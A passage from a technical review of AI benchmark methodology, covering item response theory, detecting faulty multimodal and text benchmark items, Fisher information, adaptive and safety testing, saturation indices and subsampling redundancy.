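Here *s*_img is 1 if the model sees the image and 0 if not, and *s*_txt is defined the same way for the text. The cross terms count only when the model sees both. The researchers call *b*_cross the "cross-modal difficulty", a confusing name because a high value means that the item becomes much *easier* when the model has both inputs. A test of combined reasoning needs items with a high *b*_cross.

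Suppose items X and Y both have a base difficulty of 4. For X, the image and the text each lower the difficulty by 0.5, and having both lowers it by another 3. For Y, the text lowers it by 3.5, the image lowers it by 0.25, and having both lowers it by another 0.25. For simplicity, assume that a model's ability is 1 in every condition and its chance of success is 1 / (1 + *e*^(difficulty − ability)).

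| Inputs shown | Difficulty of X | Chance on X | Difficulty of Y | Chance on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 5% | 4 | 5% |
| Image only | 3.5 | 8% | 3.75 | 6% |
| Text only | 3.5 | 8% | 0.5 | 62% |
| Both | 0 | 73% | 0 | 73% |

An ordinary run doesn't distinguish X from Y, because the model has a 73% chance of answering each correctly. Only the masked runs show that Y is mostly a text question. This example uses a single discrimination value of 1 for the whole question, as in the simpler variant M2IRT. M3IRT estimates a separate value for each of the four parts.

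Uebayashi and colleagues tested both variants on 900 items from MMMU and 1,000 each from MathVista and SEED-Bench. They used 24 models, including ones from the GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 series (23 for SEED-Bench, because one was no longer available). They added faulty items made by swapping images or text between questions, then used each method to choose a small subset. They report that faulty items made up half of each pool, but random subsets contained only about 30%. When M3IRT chose a tenth of the pool, 9% of its chosen items were faulty on MMMU, 5% on MathVista and 14% on SEED-Bench. M2IRT did better, at 4%, 1% and 5%.

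The benefit for rankings was smaller. On MMMU, the Spearman correlation with the original ranking was 0.89 for M3IRT's subset and 0.77 for a random subset, but on MathVista the two were closer, at 0.92 and 0.89. On a fourth dataset, VQA-AnswerTherapy, both variants avoided faulty items yet reproduced the ranking worse than the simpler methods. Uebayashi and colleagues suspect that poor items had distorted the original ranking there. If so, agreement with the original ranking is the wrong way to judge the filter, because successfully removing poor items should change the ranking.

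The estimates for individual models are less convincing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cross-modal ability came out as 0 on MMMU, 3.1 on MathVista and 2.0 on SEED-Bench, while its text ability on the same benchmarks was 4.0, 2.0 and 0. The fitting procedure restricts each part of a model's ability to a fixed range, and many estimates lie exactly at a limit, which suggests the data do not determine them well. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a small model, had the highest estimated total ability on MMMU.

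The estimated cross-modal difficulties also matched human results poorly. Nine crowd workers answered 200 questions per benchmark with one or both inputs. The correlation between a question's estimated cross-modal difficulty and how much the workers gained from having both inputs was 0.35 on SEED-Bench, about 0.08 on MMMU and about −0.15 on MathVista. The MMMU and MathVista results are weak evidence against the method because the workers got only 41% and 23% of those questions right even with both inputs.

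Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, use better human labels. They sort items into four groups: the image alone is sufficient, the text alone is sufficient, either is sufficient, or both are needed. They call an item "redundant" only if either input is sufficient. Their example is a question asking for the capital of Wyoming, next to a map with Wyoming highlighted. The text names the state, and someone who sees only the map and four city names can work out that the answer is Cheyenne. Items that can be answered from only the image or only the text also contain an unneeded input, so this definition of "redundant" is narrower than Li and colleagues'.

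The SRCoD method first estimates how much information about the answer the image and the text contain, separately and together. It then adjusts this estimate using the answers of 14 models in the four masking conditions. This should make the result less dependent on the models. If none of them can read molecular diagrams, for example, their failures don't show what a chemistry item requires.

To check the method, the researchers labelled 1,000 items each from ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench. They first kept only items that at least two of three annotators could solve when shown the image, question and options. Five annotators then answered with only the image and options, and five with only the question and options. An input counted as sufficient if at least three of its five annotators were right. SRCoD put 61.3% of items in the correct group on average, compared with 55.8% for M3IRT, 41.5%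 for comparing accuracy between conditions, and 25% for chance. It also lost less accuracy than M3IRT when only four or six models were available.

An error rate of nearly four in ten is too high for deleting items automatically. Some of the errors may be in the human labels, because annotators can guess correctly. If all five annotators guess on a four-option item, at least three will be right about 10% of the time. On a two-option item, of which ScienceQA has some, this happens half the time.

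### Faulty items among the difficult ones

A model may fail an item because the item itself is faulty. To measure how often this happens, Li and colleagues first flag an item as difficult if three models mostly get it wrong or can't clearly separate the best answer from the second best. The five PhD candidates then check only the flagged items for three faults: no option is correct, the key marks the wrong option, or another option is as good as the marked one. The "fallacy rate" is the share of flagged items, not of all items, with one of these faults.

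It ranges from 0.135 for MMStar to 0.646 for SEEDBench2+. This does not mean that 64.6% of SEEDBench2+ is faulty. Multiplying the rate by the share of items flagged gives the share of the whole benchmark that the experts found to be faulty:

| Benchmark | Share flagged as difficult | Fallacy rate | Faulty share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 0.119 | 0.557 | 6.6% |
| MMStar | 0.546 | 0.135 | 7.4% |
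| A-OKVQA | 0.157 | 0.597 | 9.4% |
| SEEDBench2+ | 0.397 | 0.646 | 25.6% |
| MME-RealWorld | 0.666 | 0.480 | 32.0% |

The benchmarks rank very differently by overall share of known faults than by fallacy rate. POPE's fallacy rate is four times MMStar's, but its overall share of known faults is slightly lower. MME-RealWorld has the highest share in the table, despite a lower fallacy rate than POPE. These shares are minimums because the experts did not look for faults among the items that models answered easily.

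The experts could also be wrong about specialized questions, so Li and colleagues accepted a key that two of the five judged correct if two others thought no option was right. They assumed that the first two knew the field.

### How bad keys create a false ceiling

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and 80 of them have the wrong key. A model that knows every true answer scores 920, or 92%. The leaderboard suggests eight points of room for improvement, but there is none. If *f* is the faulty share, *p* is the model's accuracy on sound items and *g* is how often it happens to match a faulty key, then

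score = (1 − *f*) · *p* + *f* · *g*

If *g* is zero, a model can score at most 1 − *f*. A model that scores higher must be matching some of the wrong keys, by luck or because it saw them in training.

The ceiling drops much further if a developer makes a "hard" version by keeping only the items that current models fail. If those models solve 820 of the 920 sound items, the hard version consists of the other 100 sound items and all 80 faulty ones. A perfect model would then score 100 out of 180, or 56%, and anyone who trusts the key would wrongly conclude that it had failed the other 80 items.

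The same arithmetic explains why easy benchmarks can have high fallacy rates. In this example, 80 of the 180 difficult items are faulty, a rate of 0.44. If better models fail only 20 of the sound items, the rate rises to 0.80 (80 of 100), although no key has changed. Reports of a fallacy rate therefore need to include the names and dates of the models that flagged the items.

### Finding faulty items from response patterns

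Strong models do worse than weak ones on an item whose answer key is wrong. Suppose a weak model can solve 40% of the questions and a strong one 95%, and both pick at random among four options on the rest. On items with correct keys, they score 55% and 96%. On items with wrong keys, they match the key only when a random pick lands on it, which happens 15% of the time for the weak model and about 1% for the strong one.

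This reversal shows up in the response matrix. The five models in the six-item table near the start scored 5, 4, 4, 3 and 1. If only the two weakest solved a new item, its column would be 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, and its correlation with the total scores would be −0.84. Item 5, which only the two strongest solved, has a correlation of +0.66.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, give this idea a formal basis. Developers who report an average score assume that it contains everything the test can show about a model's ability. Truong and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, no two items should be negatively correlated and every item should correlate positively with the total score. They flag items that break these rules by checking each item's average correlation with the other items, its correlation with the total score, and its "scalability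 coefficient", which compares its covariance with the other items to the covariance expected by chance.

They applied the method to nine benchmarks, and experts reviewed the flagged items. In the best case, 84% of the flagged items had clear flaws. They then tested the method more closely on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in which earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 items as invalid. The three signals identified faulty items faster than two simpler measures of disagreement among models. Many of the items near the top of the list were faulty, but fewer were further down, and no single signal identified every faulty item.

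Correcting GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. If about 9% of the items are faulty, correction can raise a score by only about nine points, so the models' scores must have been close together, and DeepSeek-R1 must have lost an unusual number of points on faulty items. Such a jump is unlikely when scores are widely spread, but close scores are common among the best models on old benchmarks.

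Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, look for a wider range of patterns. For instance, middling models may do better than both weak and strong ones on an ambiguous question, if a second reading leads the strong ones to a different answer. For each pair of items, the method finds the best-fitting curve that never falls and calculates how much of the variance in one item's results the curve explains. It then adds a plus or minus sign to show the direction of the relationship. An item's fit is the average over all its pairs, and reviewers start with the items that fit worst.

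When answers are marked only right or wrong, the formula reduces to the square of the correlation between two items if that correlation is positive. If it is negative, the value is zero, because the best curve that never falls is a flat line. An item with a wrong key ends up at the bottom because it correlates positively with so few others. The method can add more where graders give partial credit.

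Hardy and colleagues compared the new method with a wide range of older statistics on three AI benchmarks and two tests for people. They measured how often a randomly chosen bad item ranked as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, and the new method was consistently among the best. They present it as a way to order items for human review. It doesn't show whether a suspicious ranking comes from a wrong key, faulty grading, ambiguity or a question that tests the wrong skill.

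### When most of the items are faulty

Response patterns show which items differ from the rest of the test, so they can be used to find faulty items only if the rest is mostly sound. In a badly translated benchmark, the few good items might be the ones that stand out, and experts then have to read the questions.

In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed samples from 12 Icelandic benchmarks and marked each item as valid, flawed, or severely flawed. They found no valid items among 250 from a machine-translated HellaSwag, and fewer than 10% valid in a machine-translated MMLU, though that sample had only 28 items. They found no severely flawed items in a version of WinoGrande that people had translated and adapted. One reading comprehension item, from a benchmark whose developers reported using no machine translation, asked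 for a country, but the correct answer, "Turkey", had been translated as the Icelandic word for the bird.

These shares do not translate directly into false ceilings, because the experts counted clumsy language as a flaw, and a model may still understand a clumsy question and choose the marked answer. The experts also disagreed about severity. Their agreement on the HellaSwag sample was only 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect, entirely because they differed on which items were flawed and which were severely flawed. Finding out how much the scores change would require correcting the items and running the models again.

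### When the item is sound and the strong models are wrong

Weak models might also beat strong ones on a sound question with a correct key. The question may invite a common misconception that the strong models have absorbed from their training data, while weaker models guess and are sometimes right. The results look the same as for a wrong key, so a filter based on response patterns will flag both kinds of question.

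Truong and colleagues show where their proof stops applying. If a test involves several skills, the covariance of two items has the same sign as

**λ**ⱼᵀ **Σ** **λ**ₖ

where **λ**ⱼ and **λ**ₖ list how much each skill helps on the two items, and **Σ** contains the covariances of the skills across the models tested. If one item needs only the first skill and the other only the second, this is just the covariance of the two skills. When models that are better at one tend to be worse at the other, two perfectly sound items will be negatively correlated.

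Hardy and colleagues argue that it may be reasonable to assume a single ability in language models, since they all learn mainly by predicting text from the internet. This assumption is plausible for a broad mix of models but less so for a selected group. In Sha and Zhao's group of 188 models, for example, scores on MATH and MuSR were negatively correlated. If a test combined the two, with far more questions from MATH, many sound MuSR questions would probably look faulty.

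For this reason, flagged items should be reviewed, ideally by someone who doesn't know which models passed them. Even at the best precision that Truong and colleagues report, 16 of every 100 flagged items had no clear flaw. Deleting every flagged item would tend to remove sound questions on which the strongest models do badly, which would raise those models' scores and hide a real weakness.

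## Difficulty and the information one question gives

An item can have a correct answer key and require every part of its input, but still be useless for comparing a group of models because it is much too easy or much too hard for all of them. Finding such items requires a measure of difficulty, and researchers use at least five.

### Five measures of difficulty

The simplest measure of an item's difficulty is its failure rate, the share of a stated group of models that get it wrong. Anyone with a response matrix can calculate it, but it changes with the group, and an item with a wrong answer key can look very difficult.

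Human ratings of difficulty don't depend on a group of models. Li and colleagues had five PhD candidates rate 100 random items from each of 19 benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 5. But people and models find different questions hard. Li and colleagues think the best questions are common sense for people and still too hard for models, and human raters would presumably call those easy.

An option that takes less computation is to predict difficulty from an item's surface features. Li and colleagues tried four: how much texture the image has, how complex the question's grammar is, how close the answer options are in meaning, and whether the question concerns a small detail of the image. These features can miss large differences in difficulty. POPE and HallusionBench both have yes-or-no answers and have almost the same values for grammar, options and detail. The only clear difference is that POPE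 has more texture, which would suggest that it is harder. Yet when Li and colleagues ran models on both, they classed 11.9% of POPE and 46.5% of HallusionBench as difficult.

Those percentages come from their main measure, which uses three models: GPT-4o, InternVL-2.5 and QwenVL-2.5. Each model gives its best answer and a second choice. An item counts as difficult if the models' joint best answer is wrong, or if the same two options are the top two choices of all three models (GPT-4o might choose B and then C, while the others choose C and then B). A benchmark's difficulty is the share of items that meet the first condition plus the share that meet the second. MME-RealWorld has the highest difficulty, at 0.516 + 0.150 = 0.666, and POPE the lowest, at 0.099 + 0.020 = 0.119.

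Models usually get the wavering items right, so the sum isn't a failure rate. In A-OKVQA, these items make up about half of the score (0.077 of 0.157). Across the 19 benchmarks, the measure still has a correlation of about 0.9 with the human ratings. It also reflects the three models used, which are all from 2024 or early 2025. The same items would very likely be easier for models from late 2026.

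The fifth measure is an item's position on a fitted ability scale. It takes more work to estimate than the other four, but it is the only one that shows how much an item can reveal about a particular model.

### Items that every model passes or fails

If a share *p* of models pass an item, the variance of its column in the response matrix is *p*(1 − *p*). The variance is 0.25 when half of the models pass, 0.09 when 90% pass, about 0.01 when 99% pass, and zero when all pass or all fail. Multiplying the variance by the square of the number of models gives the number of pairs of models that the item separates.

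By this standard, items of medium difficulty are the most useful. Li and colleagues instead treat higher difficulty as better, with no upper limit. The two views suit different purposes. Developers can learn a lot about what to fix from an item that every model fails, but that item is no help in deciding which model is better.

### The two-parameter curve and its Fisher information

The two-parameter model is a common version of item response theory. It gives the chance that a model of ability *θ* answers an item correctly as

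*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

A question's difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Its discrimination, *a*, determines how steeply that chance rises around that point. Analysts estimate the abilities and item properties that best fit the response matrix. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so a difficulty of 2 can be interpreted only relative to the population of models used to set the scale.

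Fisher information follows from this curve. Let *u* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to ability is then *a*(*u* − *P*), which is the gap between the result and the prediction, multiplied by the discrimination. Fisher information is the variance of that slope:

*I*(*θ*) = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*)

The *P*(1 − *P*) looks like the variance above, but *P* is now one model's chance of success and not the pass rate of a group. If items are independent once ability is fixed, their information adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the total. (Correlated items add up to less, as a later section explains.)

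| Discrimination | Item's difficulty | Chance of success | Information per item | Standard error with 100 such items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | equal to the model's ability | 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | three units too easy | 95% | 0.045 | 0.47 |
| 2 | equal to the model's ability | 50% | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | three units too easy | 99.8% | 0.01 | 1.01 |

A hundred items that are three units too easy give about as much information as 18 well-matched ones when *a* is 1, but only about as much as one when *a* is 2. An item with a higher *a* gives more information near its own difficulty but less far from it, because its curve flattens out sooner. An item with *a* = 2 gives more information than one with *a* = 1 only within about 1.7 units of its difficulty.

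If models can't guess, an item three units too difficult gives the same information, 0.045, as one three units too easy. If they can guess among four options, their chance of success never falls below 25%. With *a* = 1, a matched item then gives 0.15, an item three units too easy gives 0.033, and an item three units too difficult gives 0.006, because a correct answer to it is usually luck. Multiple-choice tests therefore lose more information from items that are too difficult than from those that are too easy.

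The difficulty of the items can have a large effect on a comparison between models. Suppose two strong models have abilities of 3.0 and 3.5, and all items have a discrimination of 1. On 100 items of difficulty 0, the better model leads by an average of 1.8 correct answers, and chance variation in that lead has a standard deviation of about 2.7. On 100 items of difficulty 3.25, the average lead is 12.4, with a standard deviation of 7.0. For two weak models with abilities of −0.25 and 0.25, 100 items of difficulty 0 give the same average lead of 12.4. The most useful difficulty therefore depends on the models being compared, and a "hard" benchmark can be a poor choice for comparing small models.

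By the slope formula, the best ability estimate is the one at which the sum of *a*(*u* − *P*) over all items is zero. When models answer the same items, the estimate depends only on the total discrimination of the items each model got right. A correct answer to a difficult item therefore counts the same as a correct answer to an easy item with the same discrimination. Difficulty matters to the estimate when models answer different items.

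### Choosing items for each model

Adaptive exams for people give stronger candidates harder questions. Hofmann and colleagues apply this idea to language models in a method called Fluid Benchmarking. They first fit the two-parameter model to a benchmark's existing results. Every language model they test then starts with the same item. After each answer, a program estimates the language model's ability and picks the remaining item with the most Fisher information at that ability, until it has used a set number of items.

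They fitted the items using 102 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by the company Hugging Face, and six benchmarks: ARC Challenge, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande. They tested six other models, from Pythia-2.8B to K2-65B, at 61 to 94 checkpoints each during training. To see which part of the method helped, they also tried random items, scored either by ordinary accuracy or by fitted ability.

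| Items per benchmark | Method | Rank error | Fluctuation | Steadiness of rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 29.0 | 0.47 |
| 10 | random items, fitted ability | 14.1 | 18.2 | 0.48 |
| 10 | adaptive items, fitted ability | 10.1 | 10.7 | 0.76 |
| 500 | random items, accuracy | 9.1 | 10.2 | 0.79 |
| 500 | random items, fitted ability | 8.4 | 10.9 | 0.85 |
| 500 | adaptive items, fitted ability | 8.3 | 4.9 | 0.88 |

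For two benchmarks that target the same capability, such as MMLU and ARC Challenge, rank error is the distance between a model's rank on one and its rank by accuracy on the other. Fluctuation is how much the score moves between successive checkpoints, relative to its overall change. Steadiness is the rank correlation between training progress and the score.

Fitted abilities account for more than half of the improvement in rank error. They also account for more than half of the drop in fluctuation with ten items, but with 500 items all of it comes from adaptive selection. The advantage in rank error shrinks from 9.9 with ten items to 0.8 with 500, so the method is most valuable when each item is expensive to run. The method also tends to avoid mislabelled items, which usually have low discrimination. Sets of 100 random MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, compared with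 0.01 for adaptive sets of the same size.

A tester can stop once the standard error is small enough, instead of fixing the number of items in advance. Hofmann and colleagues stopped when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. For OLMo1-7B on HellaSwag, this took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

These results concern models in training, whose ability changes greatly from the first checkpoint to the last. Separating finished models of similar ability is harder.

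### Adaptive safety tests

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the same method to six safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as a correct one. They repeatedly held out ten models, fitted the item parameters on the rest, and checked how well a few items reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of the ten, with a target Spearman correlation of 0.90.

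| Benchmark | Models | Items in full | Items used | Correlation, adaptive items | Correlation, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafety | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

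Using six of AIR-Bench's 5,694 items is a 99.9% reduction, but most of it is possible because the full benchmark is far larger than it needs to be for ranking these models. With 38 items, a 99.3% reduction, the correlation was 0.93 when the items were chosen at random and 0.94 when they were chosen adaptively.

Adaptive selection didn't help on HarmBench, and on SafetyBench it did worse than random selection, which reached 0.90 with about 556 items. Poor estimates may be part of the reason, because holding out ten models leaves only 19 models to estimate two properties for each of SafetyBench's 11,435 items. But with 19 items, adaptive selection was well ahead on SafetyBench, at about 0.71 against 0.46 for random selection.

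Spagliardi and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that adaptive selection will help when discrimination varies a lot between items, because there are then a few highly discriminating items to find. They measure this variation as the standard deviation divided by the mean. The rule is a rough guide at best, since SimpleSafety had the least variation (0.46) and still gained a lot from adaptive selection, while HarmBench had more (0.61) and gained nothing.

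They also report that fitted abilities separate models whose raw safety scores are close together. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, and their abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. This overstates what the fit adds, because the raw scores already show a large difference. On 1,000 items, a score of 0.957 means 43 unsafe responses and a score of 0.999 means one. The ability scale spreads out the scores near the ceiling but adds no evidence beyond the responses themselves, and the highest estimates rest on only a handful of failures.

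### When the difficulty estimates are uncertain

Adaptive selection treats each item's difficulty and discrimination as known, but these values are guesses when few models have been tested. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimated them for 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, using the results of only 12 models. It used a neural network and a four-parameter curve, which adds a guessing rate and a maximum chance of success to the two-parameter curve. By this estimate, even the most difficult items were too easy for the strongest models. Their difficulty rarely exceeded 1.0 on the fitted scale, while the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3.0.

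Zhou and colleagues also picked the 1,000 items with the most Fisher information and compared the resulting model ranking with human preferences. After they removed the weaker models, Kendall's τ was 0.90 for the selected items and 0.24 for the full set. These values fit a comparison of only seven models, which form 21 pairs. In that case, the selected items would have ordered one pair differently from human preferences, and the full set eight pairs. The result is promising, but a few closely matched pairs could change it.

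*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) estimates the uncertainty in each model's ability and each item's difficulty, using 29,309 of these items and the same 12 models. It calculates Fisher information both from the single best estimate of an item's difficulty and as an average over the plausible difficulties. The table shows the share of items with almost no information (below 0.0001) at five points in the range of model abilities.

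| Ability | Best estimate | Averaged over uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| −7.43 (lowest) | 70.2% | 9.3% |
| −1.64 (25th percentile) | 20.9% | 0.0% |
| 1.55 (median) | 44.4% | 0.0% |
| 3.47 (75th percentile) | 63.4% | 0.01% |
| 6.78 (highest) | 88.0% | 6.5% |

Averaging over the uncertainty in an item's difficulty can greatly change the estimate of how much information it gives. If the best estimate is that an item with a discrimination of 2 is three units too easy for a model, using that estimate alone gives an information value of 0.01. If the item is equally likely to be one, three or five units too easy, the possible values are 0.42, 0.01 and 0.0002, and their average is 0.14, nearly all of which comes from the one-unit case.

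Averaging therefore changes which items a tester would choose. The two item rankings had a correlation of +0.28 at the 25th percentile of ability. At the 75th percentile it was −0.40, so items that ranked high by one method tended to rank low by the other. A high average does not show that an item is good, because an item can get one simply because nobody knows how difficult it is.

When Mandujano Reyes chose 100 to 1,000 items by each method, the averaged version came closer to the full set's ranking in all eight comparisons. With 50 items, the best-estimate version came closer in both comparisons. Neither version reliably beat random selection. He attributes this to the test, because the target ranking came from the same fitted model and almost any reasonable subset could recover it. That is plausible, but an advantage over random selection remains unproven on this data. The uncertainty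 about the models was also large, and he could order only two of the 66 possible pairs with more than 95% confidence.

### Models with different strengths

The two-parameter curve places models on a single ability scale, so it assumes that a model with higher ability has a better chance than one with lower ability on *every* item with positive discrimination. This is a strong assumption, and real models often don't fit it.

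*Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A version of Phi-3-mini got 3,253 items right and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B got 3,239, but on 2,158 items exactly one of the two was right.

Two models of equal ability will often disagree by luck, so that count doesn't prove that the models have different strengths. If every item were equally difficult and each model got about 56% right at random, they would disagree on about 2,830 items. The differences between whole tasks are better evidence. On the order of adjectives, the Phi model got 92.0% right and DeepSeek got 56.0%, while on geometric shapes Phi got 21.6% and DeepSeek got 55.6%. Each task has 250 items, so luck can't explain gaps of more than 30 points, and a single scale of ability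 can't rank each model above the other.

Some of these differences have little to do with skill. On a set of yes-or-no logic puzzles called Web of Lies, a model named BgGPT correctly answered all 122 puzzles whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No". Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. Both scored about 50%, and neither score shows any ability to solve the puzzles.

Luo and colleagues place models and items on a two-dimensional map. The predicted chance of success falls as the distance between a model and an item grows. They also estimate how much each model gains or loses on items with a particular correct answer, such as "Yes" or "B". Leaving these gains and losses out of the score moved the Phi model from 396th place to 814th and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th. The median model moved 61 places.

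The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily right. In a separate test with 17 models, Luo and colleagues compared rankings based on option letters with a ranking based on the full text of the options. Adjusting for the letters lowered the correlation from 0.98 to 0.88. Hofmann and colleagues also got worse results when they modeled several abilities per benchmark instead of one. A single scale may therefore be good enough for ranking models on one benchmark, but it is a poor basis for choosing a model for a particular task. An item's Fisher information can also be quite wrong for a model with unusual strengths.

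The assumption may well fail for safety. Spagliardi and colleagues point out that a model may refuse direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material the model reads.

### Few models, many of them related

Exams for people can draw on thousands of test-takers, but AI benchmarks often have many more items than models. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) explain in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that repeated runs can reduce the noise in one model's results but do not add another test-taker. In their simulations, the error in estimated item properties fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many models.

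One remedy is to get more information from each model by using the probability it gives each answer option, which is available for many open models. A model that puts 90% on the right answer has done better than one that puts 40% on it, even if both answers count as correct. In the simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models marked right or wrong reduced the item error slightly more than adding another 100 marked right or wrong. However, the simulations assumed that a probability has the same average as a right-or-wrong mark and varies less. On real MMLU data, the average probability of the correct option was systematically lower than accuracy. Some developers also don't release these probabilities, and models that reason before answering have no direct equivalent.

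The usual standard errors assume that test-takers are independent, but many of the 6,544 model entries in Takayama and Shimizu's MMLU data are variants of the same few base models. If a hundred entries are fine-tuned copies of one base model, they will tend to fail the same items for the same reason, and the estimates will look more certain than they are. In high school government and politics, models derived from Mistral formed a separate band in a plot of ability against average probability. The band merged with the others when Takayama and Shimizu weighted items by discrimination, but they caution that the estimation method guarantees this, so the merging isn't evidence that the families behave alike.

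Difficulty estimates can also be unstable when an item's discrimination is near zero. The software Takayama and Shimizu used calculates difficulty, *b*, by dividing by the discrimination, so a tiny error in a near-zero discrimination can change the difficulty a lot. In high school mathematics, 121 of the 270 items had a fitted discrimination of exactly zero. Success on those items had no positive relationship with ability for these models, so a difficulty value for those items would be meaningless.

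### How difficulty runs out

As models improve, questions that were once the right difficulty become too easy. Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation in 29 of 60 text benchmarks. They distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable but still far below the highest score that seems possible. A later kind of model may score higher than existing ones on a stagnated benchmark, as reasoning models did on some older tests.

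Their index compares the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *n*_eff]

saturation = *e*^(−*R*²)

The value is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues set the effective test size, *n*_eff, to the square root of the number of items so that very large benchmarks would not dominate.

This choice greatly affects the index. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and the best and fifth-best scores are 92% and 89%. With *n*_eff at about 32, the index is 0.85, which they class as high saturation, but counting all 1,000 items lowers it to 0.005, or very low. In their check, switching to the full number of items mostly preserved the order of the benchmarks (a correlation of 0.92) but left only 18.3% of them in the same category. The order is therefore more trustworthy than the count of 29. The index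 also doesn't account for the ceiling, so some of the 29 may be stagnated rather than saturated.

Benchmark age and test size had the most consistent links with saturation. Among benchmarks under two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula assigns less noise to tests with more items. Benchmarks with open-ended questions did not take noticeably longer to saturate than multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks with private test sets did not take noticeably longer than public ones either, but the sample included only four private benchmarks, too few to show that keeping a test set private doesn't help.

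Whether a saturated benchmark is still useful depends on who is using it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, distinguish ceiling saturation, where the best two or three models score around 95% or more, from discriminative saturation, where most models score above 90%. A test with only ceiling saturation can still separate weak, middling and good models. On MATH-500, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.1 scored 87.6%, 91% and 91.5%. On one of the paper's proof-writing tasks, Gemini was close to the ceiling, but the three models' scores were much further apart, at 35%, 94% and 49%.

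Arkoudas and Batzoglou also include tasks that none of their 24 models could solve. Scores on these tasks had zero variance, so the tasks didn't help rank the models. They become informative once some models solve them and others don't, so a developer who deletes every item with zero variance loses the items that could stay useful longest. Items that every model passes are much less likely to become useful again, unless the developer also wants to test weaker models.

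If unsolved items are kept, the difficulty estimates have to be refitted once models start to solve some of them. Hofmann and colleagues note that items no model has solved all get effectively the same maximum difficulty, so an adaptive test will quickly send a stronger model to them and then be unable to tell which of them are harder. Someone also has to check the answer keys by hand, because every model scores zero on a question whether it is very difficult or impossible to get right.

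## How many questions a test set is really worth

If every item gave separate evidence about a model, 10,000 items would provide ten times as much evidence as 1,000. Real benchmarks provide less because their items overlap. Researchers measure the shortfall either by deleting items at random and checking whether the model ranking changes, or by estimating how strongly results on different items depend on each other. The two methods can give very different impressions of the same benchmark.

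### Ranking models with part of the test

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues use the first approach. They draw a random *A*% of a benchmark's items, rank the models by their scores on those items, and correlate this ranking with the one from the full benchmark. They repeat this 100 times and average the results:

*ρ*(*A*%) = (1/100) · Σₜ corr(*Rₜ*, *R*_full)

Here *Rₜ* is the ranking from draw *t* and *R*_full is the ranking from all the items. If the average correlation exceeds 0.95, the two rankings are treated as nearly identical and the remaining items as redundant.

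They applied the test to 18 multimodal benchmarks, using public results for more than 100 models, and analyzed the 50 best and the 50 worst models separately. On most benchmarks, half the items were enough to reach 0.95 in both groups, so they concluded that at least half were redundant. Reaching 0.95 took more items for the top 50 models than for the bottom 50. On RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, it took nearly 80% of the items for the top 50.

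Both groups needed far more items, over 90% of them, to reproduce the scores themselves with an R² of 0.95. This is partly because the R² threshold is stricter than the correlation threshold. If a subset's scores are the full scores plus random error, a Pearson correlation of 0.95 corresponds to an R² of only 0.89. On that assumption, a 1,000-item benchmark that reaches the correlation threshold with 500 items needs about 680 to reach the R² threshold. Chance differences in subset difficulty probably explain much of the remaining gap. A subset that happens to be easy raises every model's score, which lowers R² but doesn't change the ranking.

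### Agreement without repetition

It is tempting to read "half the items are redundant" as "half the items repeat the others", but the subsampling test can't show that.

Scores on a subset correlate with scores on the full test partly because the full test includes the subset. Suppose all the models are equally good and every result is a coin flip. Scores on a random half of the items will still have a correlation of about 0.71 with the full scores, because the full scores include those same results. For other subset sizes, the correlation is the square root of the share of items drawn. Two halves with no items in common would have a correlation of zero, so comparing separate halves is a fairer test.

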